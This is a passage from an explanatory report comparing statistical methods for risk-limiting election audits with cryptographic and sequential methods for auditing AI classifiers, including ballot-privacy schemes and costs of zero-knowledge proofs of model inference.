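| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 7.9% |

Each look meets the 5% standard on its own, but the combined chance of error exceeds 5% by the eighth ballot. If officials could keep drawing ballots forever, W would be certain to pass eventually.

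### A product that can't be expected to grow

Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running product, T, which starts at 1. Each ballot for W multiplies T by a number above 1, and each ballot for L multiplies it by a number below 1. The numbers are chosen so that if W did not really win, T's expected value after the next ballot is no higher than its current value, whatever the ballots so far have shown.

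A result named after the mathematician Jean Ville then limits how often the product can get large. If T₀ = 1, T is never negative, and

E[Tₙ₊₁ | the first n ballots] ≤ Tₙ for every n,

then

P(Tₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

With a risk limit α of 5%, officials stop when the product reaches 20. If the reported winner didn't win, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

To see why, imagine 1,000 people who each bring $1 to a fair game and go home if they reach $20. Because the game is fair, the group can't expect to leave with more than the $1,000 it brought, so at most 50 people can be expected to reach $20.

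Because "for some n" covers the whole run, officials can check the product after every ballot and read more ballots whenever they like. Even someone who could see all the future ballots and choose when to stop could not push the risk above the limit. This is useful in a model audit because, once the seed is public, the owner can run the classifier on every case it has been given and work out much of the upcoming results.

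### BRAVO at 55%

The best-known rule of this kind for polling audits is in *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012), which uses Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test. If W's reported share of the votes for W and L is s, a ballot for W multiplies the product by s/0.5 and a ballot for L multiplies it by (1 − s)/0.5.

With 55% reported for W, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. Their average is exactly 1 in a tied race and lower if W lost. The sample with ten of 13 votes for W, which passed the ordinary test, brings the product to only about 1.9. The audit can finish after 32 ballots at the earliest, if all of them are for W.

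If W really has 55%, the average gain per ballot, in logarithms, is

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050.

The target, ln 20, is about 3.0, so the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. As a check, 600 ballots with exactly 55% for W contain 330 for W and 270 for L, and 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ is 20.2. The number of ballots needed varies a lot between audits. By a rough calculation, half of these audits stop within 460 ballots and one in ten needs more than 1,200.

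With several candidates, officials keep one product for the winner against each loser and stop when every product has reached 20. The closest pair usually determines how many ballots they need to check. In an example from *RAIRE* (2019), a paper on ranked-choice elections, three such comparisons take 44.5, 246 and 6,885 ballots on average, and the whole audit is expected to take 6,885.

*PROVIDENCE* (2022) reports that no polling audit needs fewer ballots on average than BRAVO when officials draw them one at a time. But fetching ballots from storage one by one is slow, so officials usually draw hundreds in a round. A rule called MINERVA is more efficient with large rounds, but its proof holds only if officials fix the size of every round before they start. *PROVIDENCE* offers a rule that allows more flexible round sizes, and Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used it in an audit.

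For most statewide races, the sample is small compared with the number of votes. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* estimates that if the reported margins in the 2016 presidential election were right, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the result in 42 states at a 5% risk limit.

### A comparison audit at the same margin

A comparison audit of the same race needs only about 62 ballots if every record matches its paper ballot. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023) gives about 125 for a margin of 5 points, and the number halves when the margin doubles.

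A simple running product gives the same figure. For each sampled ballot, let e be the number of votes by which the machine's record overstates W's lead. A matching record has e = 0. If the machine recorded a vote for W and the paper is blank, e = 1, and if the paper shows a vote for L, e = 2. Multiply the product by

1.05 − 0.5e.

If W didn't win, the records overstate W's lead by at least 10 points, or an average of at least 0.1 votes per ballot. The average multiplier is then at most 1.05 − 0.05 = 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Each match multiplies the product by 1.05, so 62 matches multiply it by 1.05⁶², or about 20.6.

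An error in W's favor lengthens the audit but doesn't end it. A one-vote error multiplies the product by 0.55, which takes about 12 more matches to make up. A two-vote error multiplies it by 0.05, which takes about 61. A record that gave W one vote too few shortens the audit, because it multiplies the product by 1.55. *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2024) lists a larger sample of 110 ballots at the same margin and risk limit, probably because its figure allows for some errors.

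The gap between the two kinds of audit widens as races get closer:

| Margin | Polling audit, average | Comparison audit, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 32 |
| 10 points | 600 | 62 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 122 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 302 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 601 |

For a margin m, the polling figures are close to 2 ln(1/α)/m² and the comparison figures to 2 ln(1/α)/m. In a polling audit of a close race, nearly half the ballots count against the reported winner even when the reported result is correct, so most ballots cancel out and only the winner's small surplus is evidence. In a comparison audit, nearly every ballot adds evidence, though each adds less when the margin is smaller.

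This saving depends on having a record for each ballot. Many scanners can't produce records that officials can match to the paper ballots, so officials have to scan the ballots again. Fuller and colleagues report that in Rhode Island's pilot, the setup took roughly six times as long as the audit itself. They suggest making records only for the batches drawn for the audit. In a race with a 1-point margin, Florida would then need records for about 22% of its ballots, and Connecticut, which has far fewer batches, would need them for 78%.

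Stark solves this by inventing the missing records. If a precinct reported 900 votes for W and 100 for L, every ballot in it gets a record of 0.8 votes for W, the precinct's average lead per ballot. These records are wrong about every ballot, but they add up to the reported total, and the audit only has to test whether that total overstates W's lead. In an example with 20,000 ballots, half of them without real records, and a 5-point margin, Stark expects to read about 800 ballots, while a polling audit would need 2,300. If the precincts were split 990 to 10, the invented records would be nearly right and about 170 ballots would be enough.

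### SHANGRLA and ALPHA

Researchers at first developed a separate test for each voting system and each type of audit. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (SHANGRLA; Stark, 2020) reduced them all to testing whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than 1/2.

In a race between Alice and Bob, auditors assign 1 to each ballot with a vote for Alice, 0 to each ballot with a vote for Bob, and 1/2 to each ballot with neither or both. Alice won if the average is above 1/2. If she needs two-thirds of the valid votes, a vote for her counts as 3/4 instead of 1, and the average must still be above 1/2. In ranked-choice voting, auditors break the result into several claims, each with its own list of numbers. One claim might be that a candidate has more first-place votes than another has mentions at any rank. In a comparison audit, the list contains rescaled errors in the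 records.

The audit stops only when it has confirmed every claim. Testing many claims doesn't raise the risk, because if one is false, the audit can stop early only by wrongly confirming it, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Stark tested the method in a San Francisco pilot in November 2019. His software was also the first audit software to include the 2012 rule that treats a missing ballot as the worst possible one.

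*RiLACS* (2021) builds on the same reduction and gives officials a range for the winner's true share that stays valid no matter how often they check it.

*ALPHA*, which Stark published two years after SHANGRLA, addresses two weaknesses of BRAVO. First, BRAVO's multipliers depend on the reported share, so an error in that share can undermine the audit even when the reported winner is correct. If the machines report 55% for W but the true share is 52%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9 and the running product tends to shrink, so officials may well end up counting every ballot to confirm a correct result. Second, BRAVO "cannot accommodate sampling without replacement", so it gains nothing as the number of unread ballots falls.

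*ALPHA* (2022) lets both numbers in the multiplier change during the audit. A ballot for W multiplies the product by η/μ, and a ballot for L multiplies it by (1 − η)/(1 − μ). η is an estimate of W's share that officials can update from the ballots they have already read, and μ is the share W would have among the unread ballots if the race were tied. BRAVO keeps η at the reported share and μ at 1/2.

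Suppose officials in the small county with 1,500 ballots have read 600 different ones, 330 of them for W. In a tied race, 420 of the other 900 would be for W, or 46.7%. With η at 55%, the next ballot for W multiplies the product by 55/46.7, or 1.18, instead of 1.1. The risk limit still holds because officials set both percentages before they see the next ballot. The same approach works for comparison audits and for audits that sample each county separately.

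### Rivest's Bayesian audit

Rivest prefers a method that asks directly how likely it is that the reported winner lost:

1. Officials read a random sample and count its votes.

2. A program fills in the unread ballots at random, in proportions that the sample makes plausible. It does this many times.

3. The program works out the winner of each completed election. If the reported winner loses in fewer than, say, 5% of them, the audit stops. Otherwise officials read more ballots.

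One attraction is that this works for any voting system, however complicated, because the program only needs to know how to determine a winner.

The drawback is that the program needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible result is before any ballots are read. Suppose the prior treats every vote share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the first four ballots are all for W, the probability that L is ahead is 1 in 32, or 3.1%, and the audit can stop. But in a tied race, the chance that the first four ballots are all for W is 1 in 16, or 6.3%, so the risk is already above 5%.

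Both figures are correct. The 3.1% is an average over all the races possible under the prior, and most of those aren't close. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) makes this objection in general terms: the true risk in a close race can be larger than the average, and observers can't tell whether their race is close, because they don't know the true count. A bigger first sample would prevent a stop after four ballots, but the 5% would still be an average.

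The two approaches can be combined. With a prior that gives half the weight to a tie and half to the reported result, BRAVO's product of 20 corresponds to a 1 in 21 probability of a tie. For other priors, officials can lower the Bayesian threshold until the risk in a tied race is below 5%. Without this correction, a model audit could turn into an argument about the prior, because an owner would say that most classifiers on the market are good and a hospital might disagree.

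### Testing the classifier one case at a time

The triage audit can use the same kind of product. The assumption to reject is that the classifier gets 5% or more of the cases wrong, and the auditors set their multipliers for a classifier with an error rate of 3%:

- Each correct answer multiplies the product by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021.
- Each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6.

If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.6 = 1, and it is lower at higher error rates. So the classifier passes when the product reaches 20. This assumes sampling with replacement. The auditors could use *ALPHA*'s adjustment for sampling without replacement, but it makes little difference when they draw a few hundred cases out of 40,000.

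A classifier that makes no errors passes after 144 cases. Each error costs about 25 more correct answers:

| Errors so far | Cases needed to pass | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 0% |
| 5 | 272 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 399 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 655 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 1,165 | 3.4% |

For the better classifier, with its error rate of 3%, the log of the likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.95) + 0.03 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0049 per case. The test therefore needs a little over 610 cases on average, compared with 1,400 in the fixed sample that met the same risk limit. By a rough calculation, about one audit in 15 would run past 1,400. A classifier with an error rate of 1% would need only about 190 cases on average. The bad classifier, at 8%, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 20.

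The product grows on average only when the error rate is below about 3.9%. A classifier with a 4% error rate meets the standard but needs a lucky sample to pass, and only about 40% of such classifiers would pass within 1,400 cases. The auditors could set the multipliers for 4% instead of 3%, which would help that classifier but slow the audit for better ones.

The owner could submit proofs for 200 cases at once instead of one at a time. The auditors could then go through them in the order the seed determined, checking the product after each.

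### Betting against a model's fairness

Researchers have already applied such tests to AI models, mostly to check fairness. Ben Chugg and co-authors, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), imagine a sceptic who bets against a model's fairness as the audit results come in. If the model is fair, she can't expect to win money. If her wealth passes a preset threshold, the auditor concludes that the model is unfair.

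A simple version uses the earlier example, in which the classifier marked 30% of men and 22% of women as urgent. In each round the auditors draw one man and one woman. If the classifier marked only the man as urgent, the sceptic's wealth goes up by 20%, and if it marked only the woman, it goes down by 20%. If the two rates were equal, the game would be fair. At 30% and 22%, the sceptic would turn $1 into $20 after about 370 pairs on average.

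An election audit assumes that the reported winner lost and stops when the evidence against that assumption is strong enough, so weak evidence leads to more checking. The fairness test instead assumes that the model is fair, and the sceptic bets against that assumption. If she never gets rich, the model may be fair, or the auditors may have stopped too soon. The test suits a regulator who wants an early warning about a model in use, but the model's owner shouldn't be able to present the absence of a warning as a pass.

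*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) is closer to the triage audit. It tests a deployed yes-or-no classifier on a fixed pool of cases, revealed one at a time, and aims to decide in as few queries as possible whether the classifier is fair within a set tolerance. The tests can use more detailed outputs if the owner provides them, but the paper treats such tests as substitutes for an exact test of the classifier's decisions. If the hospital acts only on "urgent" or "not urgent", a test of the underlying scores could give a different result.

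With a fixed pool, the order of the cases matters as much as their selection. Somebody who puts 144 easy cases first can get almost any classifier through a sequential test. A public seed would prevent this because it also determines the order.

### When the owner states its results first

The difference between polling and comparison also appears in the work of Couteau and colleagues, who started from the theory of interactive proofs. In their design, the auditor rechecks only a few of the owner's results. If g is the gap between the error the audit should tolerate in a claim and the error it must catch, the owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g.

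The sample of 74,000 inputs from the previous section corresponds to a gap of 2 percentage points. If the owner's stated results are off by half a point, the auditor has to recheck about 600 results to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Halving the gap raises the owner's sample to about 295,000 inputs, but the number the auditor has to recheck rises to only 1,200.

They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Suppose a dishonest owner claims to have a slightly better model than it really has, and answers as if it had the better one. The two models differ on a share of inputs not much larger than g. The auditor can't detect the substitution without rechecking one of those inputs, so the number of rechecks has to grow like 1/g.

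The triage audit shows the same pattern. When the owner files an answer for every patient before the draw, 149 proofs are enough to support an error rate of 3%, while the direct test needs about 610 on average. An error rate of 4% is half as far from the 5% limit, and supporting it takes 299 proofs with filed answers, or about 2,660 with a direct test whose multipliers are set for 4%.

The owner's help can't reduce the number of real cases the auditor has to collect. When the cases come from patients instead of being generated, the auditor still has to gather on the order of 1/g² of them and send them all to the owner, even though it evaluates only a few itself. This is a serious burden if each case needs a doctor's label.

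Couteau and colleagues note an exception for claimed error rates close to zero. If the owner claims its classifier never makes a mistake, 59 correct cases in a row rule out an error rate of 5% or more at the 5% risk limit, but a single error refutes the claim.

### Graders who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that every answer is simply right or wrong. In elections, people sometimes read the same ballot differently, for example when a voter has circled a name instead of filling in the oval. Fuller and colleagues say that an audit needs a way to settle such cases and suggest a majority vote. Counting every ballot doesn't remove the problem, because people make mistakes in a full count too. Rivest still defines the correct result as the outcome of a full hand count, since most states treat that count as legally binding.

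AI audits often have no such final reading. For example, the owner's and auditor's graders may both follow the instructions and still disagree about whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. Couteau and colleagues assume that the two sides differ by κ on average. To the auditor, an honest owner's results can then look up to κ worse than they are, and a dishonest owner's up to κ better. Together, these errors can reduce the gap g by up to 2κ, so an audit is possible only if g is larger than 2κ.

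If g is 2 points and the graders disagree on one case in 200, κ is 0.5 points. This leaves half the gap, so both sides need about four times as many evaluations. If the graders disagree on one case in 100, no gap is left, and adding cases will not help.

The auditor can't simply reject the claim at the first disagreement, because honest owners would fail too. The protocol measures the rate of disagreement instead:

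1. The owner states the total number of errors in the sample.

2. The owner splits the sample in two and states the number of errors in each half. The two numbers must add up to the total.

3. The auditor picks one half at random, and the owner splits that half in the same way. This continues until a single case is left.

4. The auditor grades that case and compares the grade with the owner's.

5. They repeat this many times. The auditor accepts if the grades differ in no more than a share g/2 of the rounds.

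An owner who reports a false total can move the false errors from one half to the other at each split, but it can't remove them and doesn't know which half the auditor will pick. On average, a false total therefore produces at least as much disagreement as its distance from the auditor's own result. In the example with κ at 0.5 points and the limit at 1%, an honest owner's grades differ from the auditor's in about 0.5% of the rounds, and a dishonest owner's differ in at least 1.5%.

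The method also works for scores. If two graders rate an answer 0.8 and 0.7, the auditor records a disagreement with probability 0.1. These small differences can add up to a lot of checking when the graders are close on every case but rarely identical. In one example, a variant that ignores differences within an agreed band needs about one-twentieth as many auditor evaluations.

The protocol's weakness is that it requires the two sides to know κ beforehand but doesn't check it. They could estimate κ by having both sets of graders mark the same trial cases. The protocol also certifies the average of the owner's grades, whereas in an election audit the officials' reading of the paper overrules the machine's. Doctors may well disagree about urgency in more than 1% of cases, which would eliminate a 2-point gap. The triage audit avoids this by putting one agreed label for each patient in the hashed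 list.

### When the sample never settles it

If the product stays below 20, election officials can keep drawing ballots or go to a full hand count at any time and for any reason. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that this is safe because anything that makes a full count more likely can't increase the risk. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) sets a maximum number of sampled ballots, after which a full recount is automatic.

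Switching to another type of audit midway is more complicated. If officials start with a polling audit and then draw a new sample for a comparison audit, a wrong result gets two chances to pass. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* suggests adjusting the risk limit. For example, officials could allow 2.5% for each audit, so each product would have to reach 40.

Model audits also need a fallback like the full count. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the claimed rate isn't close to 0% or 100%, an audit that never rejects a true claim and usually catches false ones may have to examine a fixed share of the pool, however large the pool is.

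The triage audit can fall back on checking every case because its pool is finite. A classifier with a 4% error rate may do badly on the sample by chance, but it can still pass when all 40,000 cases are checked, with 1,600 errors.

A full count does more in an election than in a model audit, though. It replaces the reported result, so if L received more votes, L takes office, although some audits have ended without the full count that their evidence called for. If the full pool shows that a classifier has an error rate of 8%, the auditors can correct the rate that the owner published and refuse to pass the classifier, but they can't correct the classifier itself, and there is no runner-up to replace it.

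Many model audits, such as those with generated test inputs, don't have a finite pool of cases. The auditors have to set a maximum sample and refuse any model that hasn't passed by then. With a maximum of 1,400 cases, they would refuse about 60% of classifiers with a 4% error rate, even though that rate meets the standard. The risk limit still holds, since it limits only the chance of passing a model that doesn't meet the standard. A hospital can go on without the classifier, but an election can't end this way because somebody has to take office.

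An owner that has been refused will probably want to try again. Restarting the product at 1 in a new audit would give a bad classifier another chance to pass. The auditors can avoid this by continuing the old product with new cases. A product that has fallen to 0.1 then has to grow 200-fold to reach 20, which takes about 255 correct answers in a row.

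## Publishing enough to check while ballots and models stay secret

A stopping rule convinces only people who can check the numbers that go into it. In a comparison audit, outsiders need the cast vote records so they can add up the votes themselves and check whether the sampled ballots match. But those records show how people voted. Bernhard and colleagues say that an election should give convincing evidence of who won without giving any evidence of how any one person voted. Voters shouldn't be able to prove how they voted even if they want to, because then they could sell their votes.

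Publishing ballot images helps catch mistakes. A project in Humboldt County, California, rescanned the county's ballots and posted the images for anyone to count. *SOBA* reports that the project's analysis of the November 2008 election exposed a software defect that had silently dropped a batch of ballots. However, the way a voter fills in the ovals can identify them from a ballot image.

### How an anonymous record can point to a voter

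The combination of votes on a long ballot can identify the voter, even though cast vote records don't contain handwriting. *SOBA* gives the example of a ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of votes. Someone buying votes could tell a voter to choose a particular candidate for governor and to vote in a set pattern in the minor contests. If officials publish whole records, the buyer can look for that pattern in the voter's precinct, where probably nobody else has used it.

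Small groups of voters are at risk even without such a scheme. Ballots carry no names, but in almost every state anyone can look up who voted. The voter file typically also shows each person's precinct, and often whether they voted by mail. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) gives the example of a precinct where only ten people vote in person and all ten choose Trump. Anyone can look up their names and learn how each voted for president. If six of the ten also voted for a tax and four left that question blank, nobody can tell which six, even from the individual ballots.

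The danger falls quickly as groups get larger. If each of N voters chooses candidate h with probability w_h, the expected number of exposed voters in that race is

N × (w₁^N + w₂^N + …).

In a race that splits 70 to 30, this is about 0.28 for a group of ten and less than 0.01 for a group of 22.

Kuriwaki and colleagues measured vote exposure in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in 2020 on ballots with roughly 60 contests. If the county had published every individual ballot record, it would have exposed at least one vote of 3,492 people (0.17%). Its normal practice of reporting totals by precinct and voting method already exposes 1,088 people. Provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility is in doubt, made up 0.3% of all ballots but nearly half of the exposed ones.

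The study doesn't count votes that people reveal on purpose, so these figures leave out vote selling. They are good evidence that publication would expose few people by accident, but they don't settle the worry about patterns.

Alaska, Georgia and Maryland release individual ballot records, while officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests for them. Maricopa County refused to release its 2024 records, and a state appeals court upheld the refusal. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's summary, *Arizona Court of Appeals Affirms Denial of Public Records Request*, earlier voluntary releases don't remove the legal protection. Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Have the Right to a Secret Ballot* warns that people may link records to the wrong voters. A wrongly linked voter would have no way to disprove the link.

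Places that do publish can redact the riskiest records. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Recommendations for Improving Data Transparency* (2024) advises officials to merge records into larger groups where location data make voters easy to identify. Merging still leaves every vote in the published total. By the formula above, merging three groups of ten voters into one group of 30 cuts the expected number of exposed voters from 0.85 to less than 0.001.

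The more records officials withhold, the larger the published lead must be for outsiders to confirm the winner. If officials hold back 40 records, the published records must show a lead of more than 40 votes.

### SOBA: a separate file for each contest

*SOBA*, by Josh Benaloh and four co-authors, breaks up the patterns without withholding any votes. In the small county with 1,500 ballots, if each ballot had 18 contests, officials would do the following before the dice roll:

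1. They publish 18 files, one for each contest, with 1,500 lines each. A line shows one voter's choice in that contest and a salted hash of the ballot's identifier. Each contest gets a fresh salt, so the 18 hashes from one ballot have nothing visibly in common. Officials also shuffle every file.

2. They publish a list of all ballot identifiers and the contests on each ballot, without any votes.

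3. They keep the salts in a secret lookup file.

Anyone can now count the votes in each file and confirm the winner. Observers can also check that each file has the right number of lines and that no hash or ballot identifier appears twice.

After the dice roll, officials fetch each sampled ballot and reveal its 18 salts. Observers compute the 18 hashes, find the matching lines in the file and compare them with the paper ballot. If a hash isn't in the file, they treat the record as showing a vote for the reported winner. Officials therefore can't use a false link to hide a false record, because a false link is as likely to be sampled as a false record.

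People can do the arithmetic by hand, and one sample covers all the contests. With a 10-point margin and a 5% risk limit, the audit starts with 84 ballots and can stop there if no more than one record overstates the winner's lead, and by only one vote. One person could watch the whole process, at least for a contest within one county.

A vote buyer can no longer search for a pattern, because the published files don't show which choices came from the same ballot. Observers do see each sampled ballot in full, but in a county with 150,000 ballots, a sample of 84 would include a given seller's ballot less than once in 1,700 audits.

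Some votes can still be exposed. If only five people are eligible to vote in a local water board election, that file has five lines, and a unanimous vote reveals all five choices. Whoever holds the lookup file can reassemble every ballot. A full hand count also shows every ballot to the observers, and *SOBA* accepts this because the public would have little reason to trust a count it couldn't watch.

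### Three secrets in the triage audit

A model audit involves more secrets than an election audit. The triage classifier's weights, the patients' notes and the classifier's answers all need protection, though from different people.

The owner wants to keep the model's weights secret from everyone. A zero-knowledge proof hides them, but outsiders may still learn the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a limitation of its system, ZKAudit. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding dummy neurons and layers so that outsiders learn only an upper limit on the model's size.

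The hospitals have to keep the notes secret from the public, and the auditors have to keep them secret from the owner until the owner has committed to the weights.

Publishing the classifier's answers is also risky. A competitor with enough notes and answers could train a copy of the classifier, and an answer can reveal something about the patient. But the auditors don't need individual answers to run their test. If the owner proves that a batch of 200 cases contains six errors, the running product from the previous section grows by a factor of about 2.7, regardless of which six cases are wrong.

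ZKAudit shows how an outsider can ask for any calculation on the committed data and weights and learn only the result. For the triage audit, the public statement could be that the committed model makes 42 errors on the 1,400 cases whose hashes are on the selected lines of the published list. Anyone could check this without reading any patient's notes.

Outsiders couldn't check the labels, however. If a doctor marked a heart attack as not urgent, the proof would still be valid. Someone with access to the files has to review the labels, and outsiders have to rely on that person.

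### Who sees the patients' notes

What each side learns depends on who holds the test pool:

| Test pool | What the owner sees before committing | What the owner sees after the draw | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | All 40,000 cases | Which 1,400 count | The draw, the labels and the score |
| Hashed, with the cases held by the auditors | Only the hashes | The 1,400 selected cases | The draw and the score |
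| Held by a third party that also runs the model | Only the hashes, if the third party publishes them | Only the score | The draw, if the third party publishes the hashes |

A public pool of test items works better for exam questions than for medical records, and it lets the model's owner prepare for the test. A third party can run the model without showing the records to the owner, but it needs the model's weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think such a party is rarely practical, because it needs expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides.

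The hashed pool is a reasonable compromise, but the owner still sees the selected cases. A public seed can't prevent this, because the auditors have to send the 1,400 cases it selects to the owner, who alone can run the secret model and prove its answers.

With the weights already committed, this does no harm to the current audit, but it spoils the 1,400 cases for testing the next version.

If the auditors retire used cases, the pool would last for 28 audits of 1,400 cases each. With the stopping rule, it would last for about 65 audits at the better classifier's average of 610 cases. A single audit would use up the pool if it fell back to checking every case, or if the owner had to file an answer for every case before the draw.

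### What the proofs cost

ZKAudit reports early costs, from 2024, for auditing small models. One audit tested whether a film recommender had pushed an item down its rankings. The proofs cost $0.42 for 600 random samples, enough to place the item within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 for 14,979 samples, enough to place it within 1 point. Checking about 1,000 training images against a copyright holder's work cost $108.

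Proving how a model was trained costs far more than proving its answers. An audit that compared two training runs of the recommender came to $8,456. (The protocol also uses public randomness to set the order of the training data, so the owner can't choose a convenient one.)

The time needed for each proof became a serious obstacle with larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier fairness audit, OATH, that samples 7,600 cases instead of proving a million. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, the estimated proving time was still 115 days, or about 22 minutes a case, compared with 6,227 days without sampling.

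FairZK uses no test cases, so it needs no seed or patients' notes. It computes a fairness score from the model's weights and a few population statistics, and proves that the calculation is right. For a model with 47 million parameters, this took 343 seconds on a laptop. But the score is a very loose upper limit on the true gap between two groups. In one experiment the score was 98, while the gap, which can't exceed 1, was 0.138. Zhang and colleagues found that fairer models with the same architecture got lower scores, so the method can help rank models, but it can't show that a model meets a 5-point standard.

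By late 2026, proofs covered models thousands of times larger. *zkLLMPoT* reports 130.6 seconds of proving for a test of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on a model with 13 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proof hides the weights. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

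FlashProve's standard proof covers one token of output, which is all a triage classifier needs to answer "yes" or "no". On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, it gets through about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024, or one window every nine seconds. Sable, Solberg's own system, proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. If the triage classifier were a language model of this kind and each patient's notes filled one window or request, the audit would cost roughly this much:

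| Cases to prove | FlashProve, one chip | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| 149 (owner files all answers first) | 23 minutes | $10 |
| 610 (average with the stopping rule) | 1.6 hours | $39 |
| 1,400 (fixed sample) | 3.6 hours | $90 |
| 40,000 (full pool) | 4.3 days | $2,560 |

Sampling cuts the computing bill by a factor of 29 to 268. But a company that sells medical software could probably afford the full pool, so computing cost is no longer a good reason to leave out the fallback, at least for one-word answers. The better reason to sample is that the owner sees far fewer patients' notes.

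Sable's prices are only a guide because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg intends it for models with public weights and estimates that proofs of this type would leak a secret model after about 20,000 uses, half as many as one full-pool audit needs. FlashProve's commitment is also limited, to 688,127 batches of proofs, but no audit of this size would come near that number. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit and whose proving work depends only on the weights the model actually uses.

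A more practical difficulty is that these systems prove the computations of a converted version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In FlashProve's tests on two sets of text, the converted model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Clear triage cases may well change less often, but the audit's error rate applies only to the converted classifier, so hospitals would have to use that version too.

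### Cheaper checks and trusted hardware

An auditor can also sample within a single calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the owner commits to every intermediate value and then opens only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with the older system zkLLM. The protocol saves time but gives up some secrecy, because each check also reveals the weights along the path. It may suit a customer checking whether a provider is running the advertised public model, but not the owner of the triage classifier.

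Trusted hardware can keep more of the audit secret. The program runs in an enclave, a sealed area of the processor that even the computer's operator can't look into, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. The owner could load the encrypted weights, the auditors could load the encrypted cases, and only the score would come out. The owner would never see the notes, so the pool would remain usable for the next version. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a personal survey (dcolley, 2026), names the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips as the practical route and mentions a product that links the enclave's signed statement to a commitment to the weights.

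With no proofs to compute, the auditors could run all 40,000 cases. They would then need the public seed only to choose which labels and patient files to check by hand.

Using an enclave requires everyone to trust the chip's maker and to assume that nobody has extracted its signing key. Election auditors can avoid this kind of trust because they can count the paper ballots, but an enclave that gives a false score leaves no comparable record to check. Model auditors could reduce this risk by also asking for zero-knowledge proofs on a small random sample of cases, although the model's owner would then see those cases.

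People can check an election audit by reading the ballots, so it doesn't need a proof system. A comparison audit at a 10-point margin needs 62 ballots, which take about an hour to read at a minute each, and everyone in the room can see the marks. The ballot has no name on it, so reading it usually reveals a vote but not the voter. Removing the name from a patient's notes protects the patient much less, since an age, an injury and an arrival time may be enough to identify someone. Nobody can read a classifier's answer from its weights by eye, so a hospital manager who wants to check a model audit has to run a verification program. Unless several independent teams have written one, the manager has to trust whoever did.

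## Judging a finished audit: the record and the disputes in four states

Most people hear about a finished audit from a short press release, which gives a percentage of agreement and says that the right candidate won. Colorado, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas have each set up statewide risk-limiting audits, but in different forms:

| State | Statewide since | What officials draw | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|
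| Colorado | 2017 | Single ballot cards | Statewide and county contests that the state selects |
| Georgia | 2020 | Whole batches | One or two until mid-2026, then 20 |
| Pennsylvania | 2022 | Whole batches | One selected contest in November 2026 |
| Texas | 2026 | Single ballots | The U.S. Senate race |

### Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas

Colorado has the longest record. The Colorado Department of State said in 2025 that its audits had never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system that wasn't working as intended. That statement doesn't rule out other discrepancies, such as an audit board entering a vote wrongly, and the department itself decides which kind each one was. The secretary of state reported no discrepancies for November 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

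Pennsylvania audits its elections in two ways. Under a 1980 law, each county reviews 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer (Verified Voting). Since November 2022, the state has also run a statewide risk-limiting audit after every primary and general election. Selected counties retrieve the sampled batches of ballots and count them by hand, and a program called Arlo calculates whether the evidence is strong enough to support the reported outcome (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Auditing Election Results*).

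Pennsylvania's older check is too small to confirm the result of a close statewide race. It covers at most 2,000 ballots in each of 67 counties, or 134,000 in total, while a ballot-polling audit with a half-point margin and a 5% risk limit needs about 240,000 on average. Verified Voting reports that some counties have done the check with scanners instead of by hand.

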